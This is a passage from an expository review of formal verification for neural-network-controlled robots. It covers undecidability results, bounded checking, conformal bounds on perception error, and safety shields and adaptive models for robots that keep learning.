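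The model used in the proof did not include reflected rays. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the worst network was safe in only 24% of runs. They tried and failed to train a network that could handle such faults. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), treats the reflected rays as noise chosen by an adversary.

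### Why no method settles every case

Faster computers would allow more rays, but no program can decide every question about robots of this kind. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) considered systems in which a ReLU network acts in an environment that can respond to each action in a finite number of ways. They proved that no program can decide, for every such system, whether it is certain to reach a given kind of state eventually, even if the environment has only one possible response to each action.

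Like the proof for robots on grids, this proof uses the halting problem, but it uses the digits of a number as memory. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. If the symbols to the left of its head are 1, 2, 1, the system can store them as 0.121. To add a 2 at the front, it adds 2 and divides by 10, which gives 0.2121. To remove the 2, it multiplies by 10 and subtracts 2. Functions made of straight-line pieces can do all of this, and a ReLU network is such a function. Either the network or the environment can do the calculation alone.

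This requires numbers with unlimited digits. If we round every number to a fixed number of digits, an exhaustive search is possible in principle, as it is on a grid of limited size, but there are far too many states to search in practice.

Akintunde and colleagues restored decidability by limiting how far ahead a property can look. Their bounded version of CTL can express "on every run, the robot is safe after k steps" and "some run reaches the goal within k steps", for a fixed k. A program can then write out all k steps as one set of constraints and ask a solver for a violation. For a ReLU with input x between l and h, where l is negative and h positive, the output y has to satisfy

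y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ h · δ, y ≤ x − l · (1 − δ)

where δ is either 0 or 1. If δ = 1, these constraints force y = x, and if δ = 0, they force y = 0. The solver chooses δ for every neuron at every step. Unlike an enclosure, this encoding is exact, so apart from rounding in the solver it produces no false alarms.

Checking properties written in the full bounded logic is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Every known method for such problems can take exponential time. Checking only that the system stays safe for k steps is coNP-complete, which is about as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

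Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool on an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine small networks. The pilot could respond to most of the system's advice with any of three accelerations, which gives 3ᵏ sequences of responses over k seconds. When the aircraft stayed safe throughout, the tool, running eight parallel processes, took 0.6 seconds to check one second of flight, 40 seconds to check four and 797 seconds to check six. Finding a fault can be much quicker. When the aircraft started with a slightly faster descent, the tool took 1.7 seconds to find that it could come too close to the other aircraft after three seconds.

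### What a limit on steps gives up

Like a bounded search of a finite model, a bounded proof covers nothing after its last step. It can show that a robot reaches the door within 70 steps, but if the robot doesn't, it may still reach the door on step 71 or circle forever. A bounded check can't distinguish these cases, and it can't establish that a robot always keeps moving.

The racing-car proof is also bounded, covering 7 seconds, or 70 steering decisions. It could cover every later corner if the enclosure at the end of a run fitted inside the set of start states, because the same proof would then apply again. But the car starts below top speed and reaches it before the first corner, so the start set would have to include top speed too, making the set larger and harder to verify.

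The general form of this argument is an invariant, like the one Mitsch and colleagues used for braking distances. A barrier function B expresses an invariant as a number. B must be negative at the start and positive at every collision. If the robot can then never get from a state where B is negative to one where it is positive, it never collides. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. Training checks these conditions only at sampled states, so a solver still has to prove that they hold everywhere, as Manganaris and colleagues point out.

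Recurrent networks carry a memory from one step to the next. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gives an algorithm for checking agents that use them, with no limit on the number of steps. The algorithm is sound, meaning that what it proves is true. For bounded properties the method is also complete, so it always finds the answer, but Hosseini and Lomuscio don't claim this for unbounded properties. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extends this work to several agents and to all of linear temporal logic (LTL).

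### When the sensor is a camera

Geometry predicts a laser reading quite well, but no usable formula predicts a camera image from a robot's position, because the image also depends on lighting, road texture and dirt. Hsieh (2023) calculates in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* that a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible values. It is also difficult to define which images count as showing a lane.

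Many researchers therefore treat the camera and the network that interprets it as one component, which estimates something simple such as the distance from the centre of the lane:

estimate = true value + error

The proof then needs only a limit on the error, not a model of the images. The question is where this limit comes from.

One way is to work backwards from the safety requirement. For each true position, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) constructs a set of estimates with which the vehicle is certain to stay safe, then uses simulated images to measure how often the network's estimates fall inside the set. The tests covered a lane-keeping electric vehicle and a robot that follows rows of corn, with different lighting, roads and crops. Hsieh's thesis also applies this approach to a group of drones that use cameras to keep formation. The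 proof that the vehicle is safe with estimates inside the set is rigorous, but how often the real network produces such estimates is measured, not proved. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises such work for having no formal bound on how often the estimates stay within the set.

Conformal prediction provides such a bound from test runs. Suppose engineers record the largest error in each of 1,000 runs and sort these errors by size. The largest error in a new run under the same conditions is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,001 errors. The chance that it exceeds the 951st smallest recorded error is therefore at most 5%.

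*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with reachability analysis for a racing car of the same scale as the earlier one. A neural network and a filter estimate the car's heading and distance from its intended path, and a simple rule steers fully left or fully right. The estimation errors are largest near the corner, so a single limit for the whole track would be too pessimistic on the straights. Geng and colleagues therefore divided the floor into as many as nine regions with separate limits, and split the 5% risk among them.

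Whenever the enclosure includes positions that call for a left turn and others that call for a right turn, the analysis has to follow both branches. To stop the number of branches from growing exponentially, the program merges similar ones into a single larger enclosure:

| Most branches kept per step | Computing time | Guaranteed distance from the walls |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49 hours | 9.0 cm |
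| 50 | 74 hours | 19.9 cm |
| 100 | 109 hours | 21.0 cm |
| 500 | 336 hours | 21.0 cm |

The scan has 21 readings, as in most of the 2019 experiments. But the analysis no longer traces the rays, so adding more of them would not in itself create more branches. Geng and colleagues also verified a standard simulated task in which a car must climb out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from 400 × 600 pixel images, and another small network controls the car. Their regional limits made the enclosures 21% smaller in total than the best earlier method, but the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48.

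The guarantees cover only 50 steps for the racing car and 90 for the valley, and both hold with 95% confidence. If a robot makes 100 runs a day, an average of five could exceed the error limits, although not all of these would end in a collision. The runs must also resemble those used to set the limits. Limits set in a corridor without reflections would not cover the shiny one in which the verified network crashed ten times. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a separate test of whether a guarantee built from sample runs still holds in the setting where the robot will work.

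Another option is to analyse only the near future and repeat the analysis as the robot drives. A second paper called *Case Study* (2024) describes this for a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, with a neural controller and a LiDAR scanner as its only sensor.

These robots are still much simpler than the ones companies are trying to build. Manganaris and colleagues found that methods based on enclosures had mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as drones and simplified cars. Many tools accept only fairly shallow networks, whereas the most capable robots increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, for which verification has barely begun. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees, such as probabilistic ones over short periods, in exchange for methods that work on larger networks.

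## Can a robot keep its guarantee while it goes on learning?

A proof about a frozen neural network stops applying when someone changes a weight. A robot that learns while it drives may change its own weights every few seconds, so its designers need some other way to keep the guarantee. They have four main options:

| Strategy | What they must know in advance |
|---|---|
| Put every value the learned weight may take into the model | the learning rule, the range of the weight and the environment class |
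| Allow only changes that cannot break the proof | which kinds of change the robot can make, and which properties each kind preserves |
| Check the model again after each change | a model of the surroundings, and a check that is fast enough |
| Let a verified filter overrule unsafe actions | which actions are safe in which situations |

All the searches of the example robot so far have used the first option, which works well for a single weight. But the robot that Porr and Wörgötter trained in 2003 had 40 weights, and giving each just ten possible values could multiply the number of states by 10⁴⁰.

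A modeller who only cares about safety can sometimes avoid this by leaving out the weight and letting the robot turn by any amount at any time. A proof in that model covers every learning rule, even one with a programming error. The example robot passes as long as its reflex always has room to act. But the model can't show whether the weight settles, and many robots have no reflex this reliable.

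### Changes that cannot break a proof

Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, worked out which changes to a verified plan preserve which properties. Each agent follows a finite-state plan, which specifies the actions it may take in each state. The agent's next state depends on its own action and those of the other agents. An evolutionary algorithm adapts the plan through small random changes, which it makes one at a time once the agent is in use.

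In Gordon's main example, one planetary rover collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander. Two of the required properties are:

- The second rover never delivers anything while the lander is transmitting to Earth.
- Whenever the first rover delivers something, the lander eventually receives something.

If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, nobody needs to check the plan again. Every run of the new plan was already a run of the old one, so the old proof covers it. This works for any LTL property. For example, deleting a step between a delivery and its receipt can't break the second property, because the deletion also removes every run that used the step.

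A deletion can remove so much that the plan has no endless runs left. Such a plan satisfies every property, so Gordon notes that the learner must separately check that the plan still allows some behavior.

Other changes are riskier:

| Change to a single plan | "Never" properties | "Eventually responds" properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a step, or allow it for fewer actions | preserved | preserved |
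| Move an action to another existing step from the same state, or to a loop on that state | preserved | may fail |
| Move an action to a new step to a different state | may fail | may fail |
| Add a step, or allow it for more actions | may fail | may fail |

The change in the second row preserves "never" properties because the agent takes the same action from the same state and ends up in a state it could already reach, so no new action becomes possible. But suppose action *a* is a request that used to lead to a state where the reply *d* follows. If learning turns *a* into a loop, the agent can repeat the request forever and never reach the reply.

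When several agents each have their own plan and one of them learns, only the first row of the table still holds. This applies to an obstacle-avoiding robot if we model its surroundings as a second agent.

Raising a learned weight replaces "turn by 2 units" with "turn by 3 units" in the same situation. Gordon's theorems don't cover this change, because it isn't a deletion and may take the robot somewhere it has never been. A designer could instead verify a robot that may turn by 2, 3 or 4 units at each step, and let it learn which of these to avoid. If every obstacle comes into range at distance 3, two turns of at least 2 units always clear it. Learning then only deletes choices, so the robot keeps its guarantee as long as one choice remains.

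### Checking again after each change

For changes without such a guarantee, Gordon wrote faster re-checking algorithms. They start from the states where the plan changed and follow the changed action first, reusing what they can of the earlier check. In the tests, three agents had plans of 45 states each, which gives 91,125 joint states. Each time below is an average over 30 runs on a workstation of the period:

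| Change | Property | Check from scratch | Faster check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single change | "never" | 0.40 s | 0.002 s |
| Any single change | "eventually responds" | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| Allow a step for one more action | "never" | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| Allow a step for one more action | "eventually responds" | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s |

The last row shows a speed-up of about half a billion times, but this exaggerates the benefit. The slow check was also finding every error, an average of 12,553 per run, and each error started another search. The fast check only looks at the newly allowed action and the ones it joins. It never approves a harmful change, but half of its verdicts were false alarms. Gordon argues that an agent can tolerate these because it can try many other changes in the time one full check takes. The second row is more typical of an arbitrary change. Its speed-up is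 about eightfold, mostly from updating the joint plan instead of rebuilding it, since the search itself was only about twice as fast.

A slow check need not endanger the robot, because the robot can keep using the old plan until the check finishes. But switching plans can cause a collision even when both plans are safe from the start of an approach. For example, if one plan passes every obstacle on the left and the other passes every obstacle on the right, a robot that switches halfway round an obstacle may turn back into it. The check on the new plan therefore has to cover the state the robot is in when it switches, or the robot has to wait until nothing is in range before switching.

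Frequent switching can also violate liveness. Even if each plan is guaranteed to get the robot to the charger when followed to the end, a robot that keeps changing plans may never arrive.

### How a shield works

With a filter, nobody has to check what the robot has learned. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call their filter a shield and construct it before learning starts:

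1. Write the safety property as an automaton that enters an error state when a run violates it.
2. Build an abstract model that allows everything the surroundings might do.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the surroundings move first and the robot then picks an action. The robot loses if it ever violates the property.
4. Remove all the losing states. Then remove every state in which the surroundings have a move that leaves the robot no action into a remaining state. Repeat until nothing changes.
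5. In each remaining state, allow exactly the actions that lead to another remaining state.

A small invented grid shows what step 4 does. The robot shares five cells with a person, and # is a wall:

```
A B #
D C E
```

In each round the person stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell, and then the robot does the same. They must never be in the same cell. There are 25 arrangements of the two after the robot's move:

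- In 5 of them, they are in the same cell.
- In 10, they are in neighbouring cells, so the person can step onto the robot.
- In 2, the robot is in the alcove E and the person is at B or D. The person steps to C, and the robot can't get out.
- In 1, the robot is in E and the person is at A. The person steps to B. The robot can then stay in E or move to C, right beside the person, and step 4 has already removed both arrangements.

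Seven arrangements remain. In four of them the robot and the person are at opposite corners of the square, and in the other three the person is in the alcove and the robot is at A, B or D. Here are some of the resulting rules:

| Robot at | Person now at | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| C | A | stay |
| C | B | go to D |
| B | C | go to A |
| A | E | stay, go to B or go to D |

In the last row the learner has a real choice, and the shield doesn't care which action it takes.

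The shield never lets the robot into the alcove, even when the person is at A, three steps away. A filter that looked only one step ahead would let it in. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields forbid an action only when some environment that fits the abstract model could otherwise cause a violation, so how much a shield restricts the robot depends on the model. If the charger is in the alcove, the robot can never recharge, because the model includes a person who chases it. The modeller can assume that people never enter the alcove, and the shield will then let the robot in, but the guarantee fails if someone does walk in.

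### What the shield does to learning

A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or it can check each action the learner chooses and replace the unsafe ones. If the shield replaces an action, the learner needs feedback about the one it rejected. Designers can penalise the rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If they give it the replacement's reward, the learner may go on choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, because it is rewarded as if they had worked. Penalties don't reliably stop it from choosing them either, so the shield has to stay on after training.

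Alshiekh and colleagues tested this only in simulation. One robot had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid while another agent circled the centre. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. The shielded learners never crashed and tended to learn faster. Only the one that ranked three actions at each step, and received no penalty when the shield rejected one, found the best path. The other shielded learners settled on longer routes.

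In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of the simulation, and with one it never crashed.

A shield could stop a robot like Porr and Wörgötter's from learning. Under the ICO rule, the robot learns only from touches, so if the shield steers it away before every touch, the weight never rises and the robot depends on the shield forever. The claim "the weight eventually settles" would be true, but only because the robot never learned anything. The shield should prevent collisions but allow harmless touches, or the designer should feed the shield's interventions into the learning rule as if they were touches.

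### When the model no longer fits

A shield's guarantee ends when the surroundings do something the abstract model ruled out. In the game, Alshiekh and colleagues count any such event as a win for the robot, because nobody can be expected to plan for it. From then on, the shield allows every action. If the person in the grid moved two cells in one round, the shield would let the robot step onto them.

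Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, turn this loss of restrictions into a deliberate policy, which they call justified speculative control. They start from a continuous model proved safe with a theorem prover, as Mitsch and colleagues did, and use ModelPlex monitors to compare the robot with the model. Each control cycle goes as follows:

1. Check whether the model can explain the last change in the measurements.
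2. If it can, the learner must choose one of the verified actions.
3. If it can't, the learner may choose any action.
4. Carry out the action and update what the learner knows.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the robot visits during learning is safe. The proof holds for any learning algorithm, because the learner only picks among actions that the verified controller allows.

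The argument for removing the restrictions in step 3 is that the verified actions are safe only if the model is right. On ice, for example, braking may be worse than steering. But removing them looks reckless, since it leaves the robot with no guarantee at all just when something has gone wrong. The monitors of Mitsch and colleagues instead respond to a violation with a fixed fail-safe action. Which approach is better depends on whether that action still works when the model is wrong.

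Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controller from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable:

| Learner | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified actions only | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| No restrictions | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

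The restricted learner was safe but rarely useful, as it fell too far behind the car in front from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unrestricted learner, but by their own counts it did so more often. They point out that their verified model permits a car that always drops back. The comparison is also weak evidence about well-trained learners, because the unrestricted one hardly improved between 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

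In a second test, the simulator sometimes moved the cars 2 units closer together, which the model didn't allow for. When the chance of this was 5%, the restricted learner crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to situations that the model describes. When the chance was 50%, the highest they tested, this reduced the crashes from 41 to 34.

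### Shields that adapt

The robot could also correct its model as it drives. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up to this work, introduces "verification-preserving model updates" for robots whose surroundings are too varied for one model.

The simplest kind of update changes a number that the proof has left as a symbol, such as the braking rate b in the braking condition of Mitsch and colleagues. When b was 1 metre per second squared, the earlier robot needed 0.60 metres of room among stationary obstacles before it could accelerate. If its designers know only that b is at least 0.5, it needs 1.15 metres. If the robot then measures its brakes and finds that b is at least 0.9, the distance falls to 0.66 metres, and nobody has to redo the proof. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases adaptive shields on proofs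 with parameters like this one.

This only works if the measurement is right. If a robot tests its brakes on carpet and then drives onto tiles, its proof is still valid but relies on a braking measurement that is now wrong.

### Learning how the floor pushes the robot

Sometimes a whole function is unknown, and not just a number. *Specification-Guided Safe Learning for Robotic Systems*, a book chapter from Samuel Coogan's group at Georgia Tech, considers a robot on sloping ground. Its position x changes at each step according to

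x[k+1] = x[k] + u[k] + g(x[k]) + v

where u is the movement it commands, g is the unknown effect of the slope, and v is random noise. The robot knows its position before and after the step, so subtracting x[k] and u[k] from x[k+1] gives a noisy measurement of g.

A statistical method called a Gaussian process uses these measurements to estimate g everywhere. It also gives a standard deviation σ for the estimate at each point, which is small near the measurements and larger far from them. The analysis assumes that the true value of g is within β · σ of the estimate, where β is a number chosen in advance.

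The abstract model divides the floor into cells. To get to a cell, the robot aims for its centre and corrects for the estimated slope, so it misses the centre only by the estimation error plus the noise. In the first case study the cells are 1 unit wide and the noise is at most 0.2 units. Before the robot has any data, β · σ is 0.9. Along one axis, this gives the following chances of landing in the right cell:

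| Limit on the estimation error | Chance of landing in the target cell |
|---|---|
| 0.9 units | between 0 and 100% |
| 0.4 units | between 86% and 100% |
| 0.3 units or less | 100% |

At first the robot may miss by up to 1.1 units, so it can't aim for a cell right beside a hazard. Once the limit is 0.3, it can. The abstract model stores the lowest and highest probability of every move, and the robot improves it in a loop:

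1. Calculate the lowest and highest probability of completing the task, such as reaching a goal without entering a hazard.
2. If the lowest is high enough, carry out the task. If even the highest is too low, give up.
3. Otherwise, remove every state from which the task is impossible and every action that might lead to one. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. Among the remaining states, pick a region where the robot can drive around indefinitely. Prefer one whose measurements reveal the most about the slope at the goal.
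5. Drive there for a fixed number of steps, update the estimate of g and return to step 1.

Step 3 is much like solving a shield's game, except that the result changes as the robot learns. On a floor of 25 cells, the robot could at first safely use only the two left columns. Its safe region then grew towards the goal, and the calculated probability of success reached 1 after an average of 15 rounds of 250 steps. The computation took 48 seconds.

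A second floor had 100 cells, and the robot had to visit checkpoints on the way. The combined model had about 12 times as many states as the first floor's, and the computation took 44 times as long, a little over 35 minutes. Both case studies were simulations.

### Why the guarantee becomes probabilistic

A calculated probability of 1 means that success is certain if the limits on g are correct. No finite set of noisy measurements can prove that they are, because g could have a steep bump between two places where the robot measured. The theory gives a value of β for which the limits hold with a chosen confidence, but calculating it requires a bound on how irregular g can be, which someone has to know before the robot starts.

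In the case studies, the researchers set β to 2. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of the possibilities at a single point, but the argument works only if the limits hold throughout each cell that the robot relies on. The program also checked the size of the limits at only 100 points per cell. The test was favourable too, because the simulator generated the slope from the same family of functions that the robot assumed, and on real ground nobody knows the right family.

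*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers shields that work with probabilities. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to its possible outcomes with given probabilities. A guarantee about a whole run has to account for how the risks of its actions add up, so limiting the risk of each action separately is not enough. If every action carries an independent 1% risk of a collision, the chance of getting through 100 actions without one is only about 37%.

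The slope must also stay the same. If the floor gets wet, the old measurements no longer describe it, and the limits may be narrow and wrong. The robot can detect some of these changes. With a limit of 0.3 and noise of at most 0.2, it should never land more than 0.5 units from the centre of its target cell along either axis. If it lands 0.7 units away, some part of the model is wrong, and the robot should stop relying on the calculated probabilities. By then it has already moved, possibly into a hazard in the next cell.
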